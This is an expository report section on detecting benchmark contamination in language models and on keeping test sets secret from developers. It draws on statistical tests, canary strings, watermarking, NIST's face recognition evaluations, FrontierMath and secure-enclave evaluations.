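In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that, to accuse a developer, an auditor has to show that a model trained without the test items would rarely behave like this one. That requires repeating the training run many times without those items. Nobody outside the company can do this for a large commercial model, and it would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

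Auditors use substitutes, and each has a flaw:

- Items written after the model's training data end are certainly unseen, but they differ in date.
- Items from just before and just after that date are more alike, but they cover only a narrow period. The developer may also have copied the source years earlier, in which case there is nothing to find.
- Unpublished drafts of a published text were never available to the developer, but the final version is usually better written than the drafts, and publication has effects of its own.

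Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model that was never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than the other names on the list, because many web articles are about him.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add a step to existing methods that limits the expected share of flagged items that the model had not seen. This would help an auditor with thousands of items, but any such guarantee depends on knowing something about how the test behaves on unseen items, which is the point in dispute. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) estimates how much the seen and unseen items differ and corrects for it. The paper acknowledges that evidence can refute such a correction but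 cannot certify it. It recommends publishing the correction and the data so that sceptics can challenge them, which is a sensible rule for any audit report.

The objection is weaker for small models. An official who can retrain the recruitment tool in an hour can find out how it behaves without the disputed applications. But that official already has the training data and can search it for those applications instead.

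For a large model, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a random element to the test set before publishing it. The auditor then knows the false-alarm rate without needing any information about the model.

### Two wordings and a coin

Suppose someone creating a new test writes two wordings of each of its 200 questions. For each question, they flip a coin to choose which wording to publish and keep the other secret. A year later, an auditor checks which wording of each question a new language model assigns the higher probability. It is the published wording for 120 of the 200 questions.

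If nothing from the published test reached the model, each published wording had an even chance of winning, and the number of wins behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin flips. The average is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1, so 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The exact chance of 120 or more wins is

Σ C(200, *i*) / 2²⁰⁰, summing from *i* = 120 to *i* = 200,

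which is about 0.003.

This calculation requires no assumptions about the model. Suppose the model tends to assign shorter sentences a higher probability, and does so in 190 of the 200 pairs. Because a coin flip decided which wording was published, the shorter one was published in about half of the pairs, and we would still expect the published wordings to win about 100 times. The same is true of any other preference that doesn't come from seeing the test. If the author had instead published the wordings she preferred, a model that had never seen the test might well favor them too, and 120 wins would be weak evidence of exposure.

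The evidence is sound only if the coin flips were random and the unused wordings stayed secret. An author with a grudge could check which wordings an existing model favours, publish those and claim to have chosen them by coin flip. An author can rule this out by depositing a fingerprint of all 400 wordings with an outside service and then taking the flips from a public source, such as a lottery draw.

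The result doesn't show how the wordings reached the model. The developer may have collected the original test or a blog post that quoted it. This difference could decide a copyright case, but it matters much less in a safety case because quoted questions can inflate a score too.

The count also does not show how many questions leaked. If the model always favours a wording it has seen, 40 leaked questions would produce 120 wins on average (40 plus half of the other 160). If it favours such a wording only 70 per cent of the time, 100 leaked questions would produce the same average.

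*STAMP Your Content* (2025) develops a similar method. The test's creator rewords the test several times, publishes one version and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the public and private versions. The method detected a test set that appeared four times in a training set of two billion tokens.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions to test for contamination. If the dataset's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that has not seen the file would give the published order a higher probability than another order only by chance. A model trained on the file may have partly memorised the published order and so give it a higher probability.

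For a test of 1,000 questions, the procedure is:

1. Divide the questions, in their published order, into 50 groups of 20.
2. Calculate the probability the model gives the text of each group in the published order.
3. Shuffle each group about 50 times and calculate the average (log) probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order.
5. Test whether the 50 differences are above zero on average.

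The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then checked five public models against eight well-known tests and found little sign of exposure. Outside MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the only exception was a set of school science questions, for which Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001. They call this result borderline because they ran so many checks.

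The false-alarm rate is reliable only if, for a model that has not seen the questions, their original order is no more likely than a shuffled one. If the questions are listed by topic or difficulty, the original order may be more likely even for such a model. The researchers suspected that at least 14 parts of MMLU had this problem. As a control, they ran the statistical test on a model that could not have seen the questions because it was trained only on medical research papers.

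The problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks at the 0.001 significance level and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph, and a model could assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together whether or not it had seen them. The clean result for the base Gemma counts against this explanation, but it is only one control.

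An author can make the order test valid simply by shuffling the questions and saying so, which Oren and colleagues urge everyone to do. The test still detects only exposure to the file as published. It cannot detect questions that reached the training data one at a time, for example from forum posts, because the model never saw them in the published order.

### Canary strings and answers from memory

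An auditor can check whether a model has seen a test by asking it to complete or recite the test's canary string, a marker that helps developers filter test files out of their training data. A marker of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model can't produce it by luck.

Some markers are weaker. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a 28-character marker, but 22 of the characters are the test's name and the word "canary" with hyphens. Only six look random, which leaves about 17 million possibilities. To catch slightly garbled copies, its maintainers also look for near matches and score their similarity from 0 to 1. A model that guessed the readable part and got every other character wrong could score 0.79, so the threshold for a match has to be well above that.

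The test's maintainers put the same marker in their public files and on every question of a private set. They reason that the private set must have leaked if a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the public files. Two different markers would have been better, because it is very hard to show that a developer who collects text from the web missed a public page.

The best-known marker comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that have reproduced it. This shows that their training data included some document containing the marker, but not necessarily the test, because people also quote the marker in blog posts, including posts about models that can recite it.

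Google has confirmed that it does not filter by canary strings. According to a commenter on the post who had direct knowledge of Gemini, the company removes text that contains the test questions, whether or not it includes a canary string. If that filter works, a Gemini model could recite the string without having seen the questions. A model could also have seen the questions without being able to recite the string, because a copy of the questions may have lost it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings also do not stop a developer who wants to train on the test data.

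An auditor with access to token probabilities can test for a marker even if the model does not recite it. The auditor ranks the true marker by probability among, say, 10,000 others that the author was equally likely to have drawn. If the auditor flags the model only when the true marker ranks in the top 100, the false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent, by the same reasoning as with the coin.

Models sometimes recite parts of a test from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for this in a test made from real software bugs. For each bug, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying to get three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal details they could not have worked out. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced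 parts of the official solutions or the task descriptions, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

Zhang and colleagues accept long recitations as sound evidence of exposure if the prompt is short and the text had many plausible alternatives. OpenAI's examples meet this standard to varying degrees. Google's model, given only a task's identification number, produced the task description and the fix nearly word for word, which is hard to explain without exposure. GPT-5.2 received part of the description and produced a two-line fix that a good programmer might have guessed. Anthropic's model quoted a comment that the fix had deleted, so it could have learned the comment from an older copy of the software without seeing the fix.

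### Watermarked test sets

A watermark spreads a hidden signal through the wording of the whole test. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword every question before publication. For each new token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the program makes green tokens somewhat more likely. The reworded question keeps its meaning but contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

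To check a model, the auditor runs the published questions through it and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each point. If the model has not seen the questions, about half of these tokens should be green. A model that has partly memorised the questions will pick more green tokens. If 52 per cent of 10,000 tokens are green, the p-value is about 0.00003, but the same share of 1,000 tokens gives about 0.1, so short tests are hard to protect this way. The developer can run the check without handing over the model, but the auditor then has to trust the result.

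Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on ten billion tokens and added three watermarked tests a known number of times. The table gives the rise in the score and the p-value:

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; 0.5 | none; 0.5 | none; 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 points; 0.001 | 3.1 points; 0.06 | 5.1 points; 0.000002 |
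| 8 | 9.5 points; 0.000003 | 9.9 points; 0.00003 | 10.2 points; below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 18.2 points; below 10⁻¹² | 24.9 points; below 10⁻¹² | 23.5 points; below 10⁻¹² |

These results are useful because the evidence was stronger when the score was more inflated. Every rise of about ten points was unmistakable, but the three-point rise on ARC-Challenge, which had the least text, was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A difference of three points can easily determine whether a safety claim holds.

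*STAMP Your Content* compares its method with this one, using four copies and a weaker watermark, and reports that only its own method detected the exposure.

Rewording made some questions nonsensical, especially in maths, and Sander and colleagues warn that such failures can be difficult to spot. In the experiments, the rewording program and the suspect model used the same tokens, and the test loses power when their tokens differ. Watermarking also has to happen before a test is made public.

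### Fresh twin tests

A twin test directly measures how much having seen the test data inflates a model's score. Someone writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and the auditor compares the model's scores on the old and new questions. The auditor needs only the model's answers, so the test works on any product, including one that is not a language model.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set, GSM1k. The largest drop was eight points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which got 43.7 per cent on the old questions and 35.7 per cent on the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2 to 69.0 per cent. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, which also suggests that the new questions were not much harder.

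The weakness of this method is that the new questions may be harder than the old ones. If they are three points harder, every model appears to have seen the old ones. The usual significance test covers only luck in the choice of questions, not a difference in difficulty. A better check is to give both versions to people, or to models from before the old test was published. The paper also calls its significance test two-tailed, but its p-values are those of a one-tailed test. For Google's Gemma 7B, a two-tailed test would give 0.028, not the 0.014 in the table.

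Twin tests also have to be large. With about 1,300 questions in each version and a score near 75 per cent, the 95 per cent margin for the difference is about 3.3 points. With 200 questions in each, the margin is about 8.5 points, as large as the biggest drop in the study.

A gap between the old and new test scores can come from repeated tuning on the old test as well as from leaked questions. The cause hardly matters for a safety case, because the old score is too high either way.

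The absence of a gap between the two scores is harder to interpret. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines whether training on close copies of some questions in a test also raises the score on its other questions. If so, such training could also raise the score on a twin test written in the same style, and comparing the two scores would understate the inflation.

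### Fifty clean test sets

Suppose an auditor checks 50 test sets, none of which leaked, and reports exposure whenever the p-value is below 5 per cent. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A report that mentions only a false alarm, and not the other checks, would appear to show that the model had seen the test data.

The standard correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of checks. With 50 checks, each needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent even if the checks are related. If the author in the coin example had tried 50 models, her 120 wins would not be enough, and she would need 123. The auditor also has to count the checks that nobody wrote up, including different versions of the method, so the plan needs to be dated and to fix the number of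 tests, like the plan for testing the product itself.

People also misread p-values. A p-value here is the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the model has not trained on the test data. Sander and colleagues describe theirs as an upper bound on the probability that the model has not trained on the test data, which can be very different. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test sets have leaked, and a check at the 5 per cent level detects 40 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 950 clean sets, so more than half of the sets it flags are clean. At the 0.1 per cent level, the check might detect only 25 of the leaked sets but would flag about one clean set.

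The right significance level depends on how the result will be used. A p-value of 0.03 is a good reason for a market surveillance authority to ask for the training records, since a false alarm would only inconvenience the provider. Before telling customers that a score is false, the authority should seek a much smaller p-value from a method with a known false-alarm rate, or the records themselves.

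Evidence from ordinary membership inference would probably not survive a challenge in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who presents such evidence to a judge. The accused company responds by running the same method on items that closely resemble its training data but were never in it, and the method flags many of those as training data too.

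### Why a negative result does not show absence

A check may find nothing because the model has not seen the test data or because the check is too weak to detect that it has. In the coin example, suppose the model saw ten of the 200 questions and always favours the wording it saw. It would favour the published wording on about 105 questions on average, and the test would detect the exposure at the 5 per cent level only about one time in seven.

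Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leak that a check based on average scores can be expected to find. At the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detection, the share of items that must have leaked is about

2.5 / (*e* × √*m*),

where *m* is the number of items checked and *e* is how far exposure shifts an item's score, measured in units of the normal spread between unseen items. An *e* of 0.2 is about what the better methods achieved in the main experiments by Duan and colleagues. With 1,500 items, the check would then need about 32 per cent of them to have leaked. To find a leak of 5 per cent, it would need about 62,000 items.

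If a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent had memorised 32 per cent of its test, it would score about 86 per cent, and this check would still miss the leak one time in five. In the emergency-call tool's test, 35 copied calls in 1,000 could eliminate the whole safety margin, and that is far too few for this kind of check to detect.

The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that it gave the wrong number of items in all nine cases where they could test it properly, because it is inaccurate when the required number is small. Simulating the check in advance worked better. Either way, a report of "no evidence of exposure" should include the size of leak the check would probably have found. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the test set was clean or the check was too weak to find a leak.

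More data won't help a statistical test detect contamination that has left no trace in the model's behaviour. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) examines a method that looks at the spread of a model's answers, and finds that it fails when the model hasn't memorised the test data. But a model may have learned something useful from the test questions without memorising them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that even a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably affects a model, but that further training on other data dilutes the effect.

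Rewording can also hide exposure. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training items, the methods confidently classified the items as unseen. In the experiments by Shihab and colleagues, paraphrases left a weaker signal than exact copies. Yet Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on reworded questions can raise a score dramatically. This can happen without the developer intending it, because people often paraphrase test questions online. The order test and canary strings help little here, because a paraphrase normally keeps neither the order nor the marker.

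Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical checks can supplement good records of the training data but cannot replace them. A provider that submits a clean membership test instead of those records is therefore offering weaker evidence, and an auditor who can get the records should still ask for them.

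## Test sets kept secret from the developer

An auditor doesn't have to find out whether a developer trained on the test data if the developer never had access to it. For the emergency-call tool, the auditor could collect 1,000 recordings from a control room that has never dealt with the developer, and keep them on its own computers. A good score is stronger or weaker evidence depending on who holds the recordings, where they came from and when the calls took place.

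### Who holds the test set

| Holder | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in a sealed store | Accidental use after sealing | Deliberate use, and copies made earlier |
| An auditor | Use of the auditor's copy before the first test | Training on the same items from another source; an auditor who wants to keep the client |
| A public body | The same, and shopping around for a lenient tester | Training on the same items from another source; a set that doesn't suit the product |
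| Anyone, if the records are newer than the model | Training on those records | Training on related records; use in later versions |

A secret test set can still overlap with the developer's training data. If an auditor secretly picks 500 chest scans from a public collection, the developer won't know which 500 were picked, but it may have trained on the whole collection. An auditor should therefore be able to say where the test items came from and why the developer is unlikely to have them.

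Records newer than the model avoid this problem, as did the scans taken after a supplier had frozen its model. The auditor can check the date without relying on the developer's word. If the developer lodges a fingerprint of the finished tool with an outside service on 1 June, and the tool under test matches it, nobody can have trained that tool on calls from 2 June onwards. A control room that takes 500 calls a day, one in 20 of them life-threatening, would supply 1,000 life-threatening calls in 40 days, plus the time hospitals need to confirm them. For a rare disease, collecting enough cases could take years. To test later versions of the tool, the auditor has to keep the calls secret or collect new ones.

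### Face recognition tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public example of a secret test. NIST accepts face recognition software for its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) all year round. In the one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In the one-to-many test, it searches for a face in a large collection, like the stadium system in the discussion of notified bodies.

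NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that it holds and developers cannot access. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) lists six sets for the one-to-many test: front-view mugshots, side-view mugshots, webcam pictures, visa-style portraits, photographs from immigration lanes, and photographs from travellers' kiosks. The largest search covers 12 million people.

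The developer sends its software to the data, and the test then runs as follows, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, and the agency's participation agreement:

1. The developer signs the agreement and submits a compiled program, encrypted and signed, which NIST can run without seeing how it works.
2. NIST runs the program on a few sample images that the developer has also used, and checks that the outputs are identical.
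3. NIST measures the program's speed and then runs the full test on its own computers. The program may not learn from the images or contact any server. If it tries to make contact, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
4. NIST publishes the results under the organisation's name.

NIST lets each developer submit one program every four months, partly to limit "the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". NIST makes it difficult for a company to get around this limit by entering under several names. It accepts no anonymous entries, requires an email address at the organisation's own domain, and expects the organisation to have a substantial website.

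The published reports give error rates by image set, population group and type of photograph, along with speed and memory use. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its program. The developer therefore can't have NIST test ten versions and publish only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. The rule has a small gap because NIST doesn't post accuracy results for programs that crash or run too slowly.

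NIST's face recognition tests are still running. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that accuracy still differed between demographic groups in the September results. Since October, new entrants to the one-to-many test have first had to reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

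These rules deal with nearly every way a developer could tune its software to the test, and other regulators could copy most of them. But NIST tests prototypes, which developers need not sell, rather than products. Accuracy also depends heavily on the photographs. With good portraits, the best programs failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches of the 12 million. With the kiosk photographs, even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20 per cent. To find out how the stadium system performs, a notified body would still need photographs of stadium crowds.

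Relying on a single public tester can also delay testing. In 2025 NIST paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported, and developers with new programs had to wait to have them tested.

### Europe's notified bodies and their lack of data

A notified body that has to run its own tests under Annex VII of the AI Act will often need its own data. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, says that high-quality, well-documented and independent data sets are essential for such tests, but that notified bodies have no easy way to get them. Team-NB adds that its members will concentrate on quality management and technical documentation, and will not run extra tests by default.

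Team-NB also warns that scarcity could make the data less independent. Suppose ten European hospitals have enough scans of a rare disease, and a manufacturer trained its device on data from six of them. A notified body that obtains scans from three of the ten, chosen at random, has a one in 30 chance of avoiding all six. It could ask the manufacturer which hospitals to avoid, but the other four may be unwilling to supply scans to every notified body that asks.

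The main European plan that could help is the European Health Data Space, a 2025 law under which national offices will let approved users analyse health records in secure computing environments, including to test AI. Team-NB expects it to solve part of the problem, but too late. Most of the rules on reusing health records will start in March 2029, after the AI Act's duties for medical devices, even though those duties have been postponed to August 2028.

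The European project SHAIPED is working out how the national offices could support the development and testing of AI devices. Another European project, TEF-Health, brings together hospitals, national measurement institutes and certification bodies to offer testing facilities. Neither appears to be building a sealed test set for notified bodies.

The Health Data Space could even make it harder to keep test data independent, because manufacturers can apply to train their devices on the same records. The national offices could prevent this by setting aside some hospitals' records for testing before they admit any developers, which would be much easier than doing so afterwards.

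### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, as a test that models were unlikely to have seen. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. The previous best was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

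In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to who had paid for the test. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and the post claimed that they had not known. Epoch AI then published the terms. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
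- It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.
- For those 50, it would receive the problems but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finishing this set.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

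Epoch AI said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A researcher at OpenAI said the company had not used them to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown otherwise. Epoch AI also argued that AI companies benefit from clean test sets, which is true when a company wants to measure its own progress. But OpenAI was also using the score in its publicity, where a high score benefits the company. Readers had to take OpenAI's word because the holdout set did not yet exist when OpenAI announced the score.

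The holdout set was an improvement, but a limited one. If a model solves about 25 per cent of problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between 50 held-out problems and 250 others, so moderate inflation would go unnoticed. OpenAI could also have paid mathematicians to solve the 50 held-out problems. Withholding the problems themselves would have given only limited protection, because Epoch AI would have had to send them to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models.

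Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public. It now makes the public disclosure on its results page, where it also says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. Readers can therefore decide how far to trust an OpenAI score, but the disclosure doesn't remove OpenAI's advantage over its competitors.

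A newer test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, has no answer key. It consists of 68 maths problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, and a computer program checks any proof that a model submits. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the four other AIs solved none. A solution that nobody has found can't leak, although Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that parts of one may already be in the literature. This works because a computer can check a proof without already knowing the solution. A test that uses medical scans still needs an answer key, because somebody has to diagnose the patient before anyone can mark the model's answer.

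### Four ways to keep a secret test useful

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | The developer copies the questions during the test | Legal and technical work, especially for large models |
| Limited attempts | Scores reveal answers or guide tuning | A long wait to retest a corrected product |
| Rotation | Items leak or go out of date | Cost, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
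| Delayed release | Outsiders can't check the questions and answers | The published items are no longer secret |

NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers, but developers of large language models rarely hand over a model. The auditor normally sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully held-out set, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions, but everyone who handles them must then follow the rules without a mistake, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* points out.

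A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, could remove much of this risk. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software running there. The auditor and the developer both check the fingerprint before the auditor sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model. A trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an old public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions in place of a private model and private questions. The run took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

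*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests using assets that both sides wanted to protect. The first tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The non-profit AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

The method is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire. In this pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave's software, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. About half of the researchers work for Google. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company it was testing, though an accidental leak had become much less likely. The obvious improvement would be to use an independent cloud company. Trask and colleagues found that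 the extra computing was a minor burden compared with the legal agreements and code review. The pilot's model also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many.

Limiting the number of attempts makes it harder for a developer to work out the answers from its scores. Suppose a developer has seen the questions in a test of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the auditor reports the exact score each time. The developer can change one answer per attempt and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals the whole answer key in about 100 attempts. At NIST's limit of three attempts a year, that would take about 33 years. A cleverer strategy needs fewer attempts, but still far too many to be practical at that rate. The limit can also delay an honest manufacturer that has corrected a dangerous fault and wants to prove it. The auditor could allow such a manufacturer an early retest on unused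 cases.

Replacing test items, known as rotation, limits the damage from a leak and keeps the test up to date with new cameras or new ways of handling calls. But if a product scores 84 per cent one year and 80 the next, the test may have become harder rather than the product worse. NIST reduces this problem by running each developer's two most recent programs on any new set of photographs.

Rotating test problems can take a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses ten new problems each time. In October 2026, thirty experts spent two days grading five AI systems, which is more than one expert working day per solution. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

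First Proof ran its tests from 2 to 5 October and waited until 14 October to publish the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs. Anyone can now check them for mistakes, and the next round will use new problems.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes combining most of these measures in a regular exam for language models. The organisers would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted questions, developers would commit to a version before the exam, the same program would test every model, and the questions would become public afterwards. Nobody has tried the full scheme yet. Cruz and Aji concede that the guarantee would be weaker for models on a developer's own servers, because the organisers could not tell whether the developer had changed something there.

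A test set can also keep the types of task secret from the developer, to test how well models cope with unfamiliar tasks. That makes sense for general-purpose models but not for an emergency-call tool, which has one stated purpose. Its developer should know exactly what kinds of calls the test contains, but not the specific calls.

### Errors the developer cannot see

A developer may fail a secret test because the test itself is wrong. In the earlier example, the emergency-call tool could miss at most 12 of 1,000 life-threatening calls and still pass. If the auditor had wrongly labelled 15 harmless calls as life-threatening, a perfect tool would leave those 15 unflagged and fail with 15 "misses". Its developer would have no way to find out why.

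Mistakes like this happen even in well-run tests. In March 2020 NIST removed images that did not belong in its mugshot sets, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject. Grother and colleagues report that every program's miss rate fell as a result. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Most developers could not have pointed out these errors because they had no access to the answer key.

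Errors in a test set can also hide real differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Researchers could correct the test because it was public.

NIST's agreement allows it to rerun tests when it finds errors, but developers have to give up any claims against the agency. That may be acceptable for a voluntary test, but it would be much harder to defend if a failure kept a product off the market. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. An appeal about a secret test would mean little if the provider could not challenge any labels, but showing it every failed case would make the most informative part of the set unusable for future secret tests.

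The auditor can compromise by showing the provider a random sample of the failed cases and then retiring that sample. If the tool failed on 40 calls and the provider sees ten, three wrong labels among them would justify having an independent doctor review the other 30. The auditor could also publish part of the set from the start, as the organisers of FACTS Grounding, a test of factual accuracy, did with half of theirs. If both parts were drawn at random from the same pool, the error rate in the public part gives a rough estimate of the rate in the secret part. Where privacy law rules out publishing patients' records, an independent doctor could check a sample of the labels before the first test, when a correction can't favour anyone.
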